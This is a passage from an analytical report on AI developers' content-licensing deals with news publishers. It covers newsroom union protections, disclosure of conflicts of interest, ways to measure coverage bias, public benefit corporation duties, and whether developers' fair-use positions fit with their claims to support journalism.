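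Most of these complaints concerned secrecy, control over the journalists' own work and the quality of ChatGPT. The unions didn't report any pressure to soften a story, but the deals were new, so this is weak evidence about what happened later.

Thompson defended The Atlantic's deal as a way to help ChatGPT users find its journalism and to influence how OpenAI presented news. He relies on the traditional separation between business and editorial staff to protect editorial independence. In an interview for Long Lead's *Running on AI*, he said The Atlantic's editor never has to worry about being told to run a story that flatters a business partner.

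Editors who don't know what a contract is worth have less reason to protect it, but they also can't tell readers how large the conflict of interest is. Nilay Patel, the editor of Vox Media's technology site The Verge, told listeners about his company's OpenAI deal when he interviewed Thompson, but said he knew little about its terms because he worked on the editorial side (*Why Atlantic signed deal with OpenAI*, 2024).

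### What union contracts now protect

Journalists at several of OpenAI's partners have since won protections from AI:

- **New York Magazine (February 2025):** no layoffs due solely to AI, and a commitment to be open about its editorial use, according to the NewsGuild of New York's *Unionized New York Magazine staff reach contract deal with magazine, Vox Media* (2025).
- **Vox Media (June 2025):** normal editorial review and public disclosure of AI-generated material, and notice of new tools that would significantly affect staff, according to WGA East (2025).
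- **The Atlantic (its first union contracts):** staff oversight of AI in editorial work, and extra severance pay after AI-related layoffs, in a tentative agreement described by the NewsGuild.
- **Time (May 2026):** no layoffs due to AI, 14 days' notice of new AI technology and a committee with union members, according to the NewsGuild of New York's *NewsGuild of NY–represented journalists at TIME win new contract* (2026).

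The unions' summaries of these contracts don't mention any right to see or approve a content deal, or to share in its income. The full contracts may include such rights, but the main demand of May 2024 is not among the gains the unions announced.

An arbitration at Politico shows that a union contract can limit management's use of AI tools. The dispute concerned automatic summaries of live political events and a tool that wrote reports for subscribers, not the OpenAI licence held by Politico's owner, Axel Springer. In November 2025 an arbitrator found that both tools broke the union contract, which required 60 days' notice, negotiation and human oversight. The summaries contained factual errors that nobody corrected, according to the NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). The NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* reports that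 Politico later agreed to close the report tool and not to bring back the summaries. The ruling lets Politico's journalists stop management from publishing unchecked AI text, but it gives them no say over who buys their articles.

Many journalists lack even these protections. Only about one in six at American news outlets belonged to a union in 2022, and Axios has no union.

Le Monde's journalists receive a quarter of its AI licensing revenue. Similar agreements are spreading in the French press, according to the NewsGuild's *In France, AI profits go to reporters*, in which the union asks why American journalists get nothing. Sharing the money is fairer to the people who wrote the articles, but it also gives a reporter who covers OpenAI a small personal interest in the contract. A newsroom could reduce the conflict by paying everyone the same share, whatever they cover, and telling readers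 about the arrangement.

### What partner outlets tell readers

| Outlet | Connection with OpenAI | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| AP | Content licence | A standard note at the end of articles about OpenAI |
| Axios | Content licence, newsroom funding and tools | A detailed note, but mostly on articles about media deals |
| The Verge | Owner has a content licence | Editor disclosed it in a 2024 interview and said he didn't know the terms |
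| The City (New York) | Grant through the American Journalism Project | None in an article that used ChatGPT |

AP's disclosure practice is the most useful to readers because it applies to stories about OpenAI itself. CJR reported in 2024 that AP includes a note in them stating that OpenAI has access to part of its text archive. Axios gives more detail when it discloses. At the end of its report on the renewed American Journalism Project grant, it mentions the licence, the local funding and the AI tools, and states that "Axios has editorial independence." But CJR found that Axios leaves the deal out of most of its other coverage of OpenAI and out of its advertisements for local reporting jobs. Readers have as much reason to know about the money when an article is about ChatGPT and suicide as when it is about licensing.

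The City's case is less clear. The newsroom used ChatGPT to map the neighbourhoods covered in 2,750 of its articles and didn't mention that it had received a grant from a programme created with OpenAI's money. The programme's grants ranged from $25,000 to $200,000, which can be a large sum for a local nonprofit. The connection is weaker because the money went through an intermediary nonprofit, but The City could have explained this in a sentence.

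VandeHei argues that readers can decide for themselves whether Axios favours OpenAI, but they can't judge the articles it decides not to publish. Publishers that disclose their deals also rarely give the price, so readers can't tell a trivial payment from one that keeps a newsroom open.

### Critical coverage and self-censorship

The Atlantic published some of the harshest criticism of these deals. A week before announcing its own deal, it ran an article by Jessica Lessin, the founder of The Information, who wrote that publishers were trading their credibility "for a little cash". Hours after the announcement, the magazine's senior technology editor, Damon Beres, published "A Devil's Bargain With OpenAI", which named The Atlantic as one of the publishers making the bargain. Matteo Wong, another Atlantic writer, later described the partnerships as a way for developers to pay to avoid lawsuits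 and bad publicity.

These articles are strong evidence that OpenAI's money didn't silence The Atlantic. They are weaker evidence about ordinary coverage, because editors have more reason to look independent when they are under scrutiny. Self-censorship would more likely mean that a reporter never proposes a routine story. That leaves no document, so researchers would have to survey journalists anonymously about whether they had avoided or softened stories about a partner, and ask the same questions at outlets without deals. The closest published evidence is an anonymous Axios employee's remark to CJR that secrecy about the OpenAI contract had contributed to unease among reporters, but the employee didn't describe any story being changed.

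Outlets without an OpenAI deal aren't necessarily neutral either. A New York Times reporter may feel as much unspoken pressure to be hard on OpenAI as an Axios reporter feels to be gentle, because the Times could win a very large sum from OpenAI and its publisher, A. G. Sulzberger, campaigns against the AI industry's conduct. In June 2026 he told a conference that journalists had been "too quiet, too passive and too fragmented", according to the Reuters Institute's *Why (and how) news publishers should fight AI platforms*.

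Critics of the AI industry also fund newsrooms. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* describes the Tarbell fellowship, which has placed early-career reporters at Bloomberg, NBC News and The Verge. The fellows have full editorial independence and work under each outlet's editors, but supporters of faster AI development say the arrangement favours one side. The Verge's owner, Vox Media, has had support from both OpenAI and a programme backed by AI's critics. The concern that such support could affect coverage applies to both.

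### How researchers could measure an effect

No published study seems to compare an outlet's coverage of a developer before and after a deal. A simple comparison would mislead, because coverage of AI has been changing everywhere. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) finds that North American news stories about AI draw cautionary lessons unusually often, largely because the coverage is negative, and cites earlier work showing that the negativity has grown. A partner's coverage could therefore become more critical after a deal even if the money had softened it.

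Researchers could adapt the test proposed for chatbot citations by following three groups for a year before and after the deals: outlets that signed with OpenAI, similar outlets with no deal, and outlets suing OpenAI. They could take the groups and dates from Tobitt's running list of deals and lawsuits, and would measure both tone and story selection.

To measure tone, researchers would ask people to rate how favourable each article was to OpenAI without knowing which outlet had published it. To measure story selection, they would list events that were bad for OpenAI, using court filings and regulators' announcements rather than news reports, and record which outlets covered each one, how soon and how prominently. Story selection matters more because an outlet can keep a neutral tone by ignoring bad news.

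Suppose the partners covered 60 percent of these events before signing and 50 percent afterwards, while outlets without deals fell from 60 to 56 percent. The best estimate of the deals' effect would be a fall of 6 percentage points. Researchers should then repeat the comparison for bad news about Google or Anthropic. If the partners' coverage of that news also fell by 6 points more than other outlets' did, they had probably just lost interest in AI or laid off the reporters who covered it.

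Even a fairly large study might be inconclusive. With 20 outlets in each group and 40 events in each period, the margin of error would be about 7 points either way, so a 6-point fall could be due to chance. Halving the margin would take about four times as much data, and OpenAI has only a few dozen known partners. Researchers could count each newspaper owned by a large publisher separately, but newspapers with the same owner may follow the same policy.

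Publishers also choose whether to sign, and those that do may already have been friendlier to OpenAI or shorter of money. Any influence could begin during negotiations, before the official start date, and outlets without a deal may be hoping for one, both of which would make the effect look smaller than it is. Tone is also hard to interpret, because a favourable review of a good product isn't bias.

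News organisations could help by giving researchers confidential access to story proposals and editors' decisions. If reporters at partner outlets proposed as many critical stories about OpenAI as before but editors rejected more of them, editors or management would probably be the source of the pressure. If reporters proposed fewer such stories, self-censorship would be a more likely explanation.

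## Whether the deals support claims to serve the public

AI developers often say that their work benefits everyone, and some cite their partnerships with publishers as an example. A developer that buys articles it needs is doing ordinary business, so the deals support a claim to serve the public only if developers do more for journalism than their own interests require.

### What the developers say

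OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, which it describes as AI at least as smart as a person, benefits everyone. It repeated this mission to the British government in its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025). Since October 2025 its business has been a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside profit. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls it.

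OpenAI makes more specific claims about news in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, a web page it has updated during the case. The company says it set out in 2023 to support "a healthy news ecosystem" and has since worked with news organisations "both large and small, national and local". A recent example is a September 2026 programme that offers Ukrainian publishers expertise, tools and hands-on support.

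Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, gives its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. This statement of purpose doesn't mention journalism.

Google and Microsoft are ordinary corporations, and their claims are mostly about the web. Google titled its December 2025 announcement of paid pilots "Supporting the web with new features and partnerships", and Microsoft has presented its marketplace as a step towards a sustainable content economy. Copyhype (2026), a blog about copyright law, notes that leading developers consistently cite public benefits when they argue for a broad reading of fair use. Its examples include a Google policy paper that calls generative AI a powerful tool for human creativity.

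### What a public benefit corporation owes publishers

Under Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. Publishers can argue that they are among the people affected, since chatbots that answer from their articles can reduce their readership. But the law doesn't specify how much weight directors must give those people's interests.

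Suppose Anthropic's directors consider paying local newspapers $50 million a year for articles the company could legally use for free. They could approve the payment even though it reduced profits, reasoning that people need reliable information about AI and other subjects. They could also reject it and spend the money on safety research. A court would normally accept either decision if the directors were informed, had no personal stake in the outcome and reached a conclusion a sensible person could defend.

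Publishers can sue to enforce this balancing duty only if they are stockholders. In a listed company, the stockholders who sue must together own 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A large publisher could afford that stake, but it would have to show that the directors had failed in their duty, which is much harder than showing that they could have been more generous. The company must report to stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, but Delaware doesn't require it to publish the report or to discuss publishers in it.

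Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) lists the balancing duty among the issues for investors. But outside investors will have little power over how Anthropic interprets the duty. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the directors, and a company owned by the co-founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Investors would therefore struggle to stop Anthropic from paying publishers, who would also struggle to make it pay.

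Since the law requires so little, the companies' conduct is better evidence of whether they serve the public. A developer that wants to support journalism should pay publishers that aren't suing it, offer terms that small outlets can use and respect refusals to be crawled. It should also keep its promises and take the same position in court as in public.

### Paying without a lawsuit

OpenAI does fairly well on this test. It signed with AP five months before The New York Times sued, and it signed with Le Figaro in November 2026 without any known lawsuit from the newspaper. But lawsuits from others can also put pressure on a developer, and book authors had sued OpenAI about two weeks before it announced the AP deal. OpenAI also signed with Folha only after the newspaper sued, and it still hasn't signed with Denmark's publishers. Tobitt (2026), in *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest*,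 lists USA Today Co. among the publishers suing OpenAI, although the publisher already sells its journalism to Microsoft and Perplexity.

According to Ehsan, no news publisher had sued Anthropic when it signed its first reported news deal, with AP, in November 2026. OpenAI had signed more than a dozen by then. Critics can cite this difference as evidence that developers pay when they are sued, but OpenAI also had more reason to want news because ChatGPT had a much larger audience than Claude. The AP contract counts slightly in Anthropic's favour because AP wasn't suing it, though Anthropic seems to have bought a narrow service it needed for one night.

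Google signed with AP and CNN without being sued by either. Its December 2025 pilot is weaker evidence of goodwill, because the European Commission opened an investigation that month into whether Google pays publishers fairly. Microsoft signed with Reuters, Hearst and USA Today about ten months after the Times sued it. None of the three was suing Microsoft, but the Times lawsuit gave the company a strong reason to show it was willing to pay publishers.

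Davies reports that Meta's deal with Condé Nast came to light when the publisher's former chief executive, Roger Lynch, disclosed it, so the deal is unlikely to have been a publicity exercise. Condé Nast wasn't known to be suing Meta, but it was suing Cohere, so Meta had reason to take the possibility of a lawsuit seriously.

These cases show that developers often pay publishers that haven't sued them. They don't show that developers would pay if nobody could sue.

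### Small outlets and refusals

| Developer | What small outlets can get | What happens if a publisher refuses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mostly grants, training and software | It can block the training and search crawlers separately |
| Anthropic | No known licence | It can block the crawlers and lose few readers |
| Google | Possibly a place in one of two paid pilots | It can refuse Gemini training, but refusing AI Overviews costs it search visitors |
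| Microsoft | Possibly a place in its marketplace, whose first named members were large | Little public evidence |

OpenAI's claim to work with publishers "large and small" is true only if grants and training count as working with them. Nearly all of its known licence fees go to large companies. Developers can reasonably reply that a separate contract with every local newspaper would cost more than the articles are worth. That argument is weaker now that Yahoo has bought the collective licence Guaglione describes, which covers small publishers through a single negotiation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft could buy the same licence, but none is known to have done so.

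There is little evidence on whether developers honour publishers' refusals. OpenAI seems to respect the BBC's refusal, since ChatGPT never cited the broadcaster in the Institute for Public Policy Research's test. But OpenAI introduced its opt-out in August 2023, after it had trained several models, and blocking a crawler doesn't remove copies it has already collected.

Ehsan reports that publishers kept blocking Anthropic's crawlers but doesn't say whether the crawlers obeyed the blocks. Claude's reported difficulty with current events suggests that the blocks worked, though perhaps only because publishers' servers rejected the crawlers.

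Google does worst on this test, even if its crawlers follow every instruction, because a publisher that refuses its summaries loses search traffic. The separate opt-out that Google says it is exploring would give publishers more freedom to refuse than another paid pilot would.

### What happened to Media Manager

In May 2024, OpenAI announced Media Manager, a tool that would let creators say whether OpenAI could train on their work. According to *OpenAI Failed to Deliver Opt-out Tool* (2025), a blog post that quotes the technology site TechCrunch, the tool was meant to "identify copyrighted text, images, audio, and video" and apply the creator's preferences across many sources.

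Media Manager was supposed to recognise the work itself, so it could have been much better than robots.txt, which doesn't cover copies of an article on other sites. For news, OpenAI would have needed reference copies of articles, software to find matching passages in an enormous amount of training text, and a way to check that whoever registered an article owned it.

Fortune (2024) pointed out that the tool concerned future use of data, not what OpenAI had already copied, and linked it to European law, which lets copyright owners opt out of automated analysis. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for AI companies to license their training data, objected that creators would have to opt out themselves. He expected that most would never hear of the tool but that it would still be used to defend training on their work.

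OpenAI had promised the tool by 2025. A spokesperson said in August 2024 that it was still in development, and OpenAI then stopped mentioning it, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* (2025). One former employee told TechCrunch, "I don't think it was a priority", and couldn't remember anyone working on it.

OpenAI does not appear to have released Media Manager. On its page about the Times lawsuit, it takes credit for "pioneering ways" for organisations to control its crawlers. Those controls are useful, but OpenAI already let sites block its training crawler nine months before it announced Media Manager, and the controls don't detect copies on other sites. OpenAI may have found the technical problem harder than it expected, but it could have told the creators waiting for the tool.

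The other developers' records are harder to judge. Many of the offerings Microsoft discussed for its marketplace were not fully available by January 2026, but that doesn't mean Microsoft has abandoned them. Google's plan to end the annual fees it pays publishers for appearing in Google News would disappoint them but not necessarily break a promise, because its 2020 commitment was for three years. Anthropic has promised publishers very little, so it deserves little credit for not having broken its promises.

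### "Fair use benefits everyone"

OpenAI published a post with this title on 30 October 2026. The post is mostly excerpts from 20 court filings that support fair use for AI training, and in it OpenAI accuses the Times of seeking "an undeserved payday". According to Rijo, OpenAI didn't mention any filings that supported the publishers, or say how many people and groups had filed in total. It also left out the Wikimedia Foundation's brief, which supported neither side.

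The 20 filers include people and groups with no obvious stake in OpenAI, such as Public Knowledge, which campaigns for open access to information, and the Pulitzer Prize-winning journalist Ron Suskind. Others have a commercial interest, such as Khosla Ventures, an early investor in OpenAI, and the two technology trade groups that filed jointly with the main library associations. The list shows that support for fair use extends well beyond AI companies, but OpenAI chose whom to include.

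Defending free training while paying more than 20 publishers is not necessarily inconsistent. A company can believe it has a legal right to copy articles and still pay for paywalled text, a fast feed or protection from a lawsuit. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made roughly this distinction in New Delhi in February 2026. Bizz Buzz's *Defends AI use of copyright news content* (2026) reports that he defended training on news as fair use but said OpenAI wanted to explore new business models with creators when it displayed quotations from their work.

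In its case against book authors, OpenAI argues that the loss of licensing fees is "not legally cognizable", meaning that a court shouldn't count it as harm. OpenAI can hold this position and still pay for some licences, because paying someone to drop a doubtful claim doesn't concede that the claim is valid.

Some of OpenAI's public statements are harder to reconcile with what else is known:

- OpenAI writes that its models are "trained on publicly available data". It has also bought training rights to AP's archive and Axel Springer's paywalled articles, and it reports licensed data in its European disclosures.
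- It writes that its use of works does not substitute for the originals. Its head of ChatGPT wrote internally that its products were "largely substitutive", although the context of that message could matter.
- It says that publishers partnered with it to reach new audiences and build products, but doesn't mention on the page that it pays for their articles.

The last omission, of the payments, is striking because they are some of OpenAI's best evidence that it supports journalism. But mentioning them would be awkward on a page where OpenAI argues that the Times doesn't deserve to be paid.

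Google's statements are also hard to reconcile. In September 2025 its lawyers told a federal court in an advertising case that the open web was "already in rapid decline", while it was telling publishers that its search engine still served the web well. Google later said it had meant display advertising on the open web. Microsoft's position is more coherent, since it defends training as fair use and built its marketplace to pay for articles used in answers. However, it is also defending its use of retrieved articles against the Times.

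### What Anthropic tells courts and investors

Anthropic's first news deal is a smaller change in its position than it might seem. In its case against book authors, Anthropic (2025) argued that licensing was not a practicable way to assemble the data needed to build Claude, or even just the books. Paying AP for election data doesn't contradict that argument, because Anthropic could easily find AP and needed one contract instead of millions.

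Anthropic told investors much the same in October 2026. In the risk factors quoted in *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026), the company says courts in the United States and elsewhere have not authoritatively resolved how some copyright doctrines apply to training. It also states a good-faith belief in fair use.

A securities filing is better evidence of a company's position than a blog post, because investors can sue over misleading statements. But claiming "good faith" also has a legal use. American courts can award much higher damages for wilful infringement, and a developer that reasonably believed its copying was lawful has a defence against that charge.

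Anthropic is therefore more consistent than OpenAI, largely because it has claimed to do less for publishers. Consistency matters in a company that asks the public to trust it, but it doesn't fund newsrooms. Ehsan writes that investors still don't know whether the AP payment was a one-off or the start of a regular expense.

### The critics' case

Critics argue that developers' payments go mostly to powerful publishers. If OpenAI or Meta were paying to sustain journalism, more of the money would go to newsrooms in danger of closing. The largest reported contracts went to News Corp, whose net income rose 43 percent to $215 million in the quarter it reported in November 2026, according to Ehsan. Unlike a town newspaper, The New York Times, which reported $4 million in AI litigation costs, can afford to keep suing developers that don't pay.

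News Corp's chief executive, Robert Thomson, is "optimistic that other platforms will choose compensation over confiscation". He has an obvious interest in more payments, and many developers would reject the word "confiscation". But his wording reflects the critics' view that developers owe publishers a licensing deal and are not doing them a favour by signing one.

This argument is strong against the claim that the deals are a public service, but weaker against the deals themselves. Nobody expects developers to buy electricity from the neediest power company. Developers invite a different standard only when they present purchases from large publishers as support for journalism in general.

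The critics also have a legal point. Copyhype stresses that courts must weigh the fair use factors in light of copyright's purposes, which include rewarding people for producing new work. If unpaid copying leads newspapers to put more of their reporting behind paywalls or stop producing it, the public loses something too, even if chatbots become more useful.

### The case for free training

Defenders of fair use say that the public already benefits when developers can train on published work without permission. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that has intervened in several of these cases, warns that the lawsuits threaten creative expression, legal research and scientific progress, and that the outcome could leave a few companies in control of AI. Requiring payment might protect the companies that publishers are suing, since universities and start-ups often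 couldn't afford to pay.

A ruling against OpenAI could also affect libraries. In 2014 an American appeals court held that fair use allowed libraries to copy whole books so that researchers could search them and people with visual impairments could read them. A narrow ruling against OpenAI could leave those uses alone, but libraries can't be sure in advance that it would be narrow. The American Council of the Blind joined the library associations' filing.

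In its statement supporting OpenAI, the United States (2026) argues that restricting the development of language models would hold back scientific progress and prosperity. It cites an OpenAI model's disproof of a central conjecture in geometry and Claude's work on protein design. These benefits are large, but whether newspapers should be paid depends on how much worse the models would be if developers had to license news or leave it out.

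News may add little to a large English-language model. In an experiment by Fan and colleagues, removing more than a thousand news publishers from the training data barely changed small models' test scores. If news adds little, a rule requiring payment for it would do little damage to science, but publishers would also have a weak claim to large training fees. The defenders' argument that such a rule would harm science is much stronger for the web as a whole, where most authors are impossible to find and pay.

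Paying for retrieval fits this view well. A developer could treat training as a free public use, like reading in a library, and pay publishers when it serves their recent reporting to readers. The public would keep the benefits of models trained on a wide range of text, and publishers would earn income from the uses most likely to replace visits to their sites.

OpenAI's contracts only partly follow that principle. In Yang's data, OpenAI's models cited Reuters more than any other news outlet, although Reuters has no known contract with OpenAI. Some of those answers may have used only facts, and Reuters may earn something through its agreement with Microsoft. But a developer that paid for retrieval on principle would pay the publishers whose reporting it used, even those without their own contracts.
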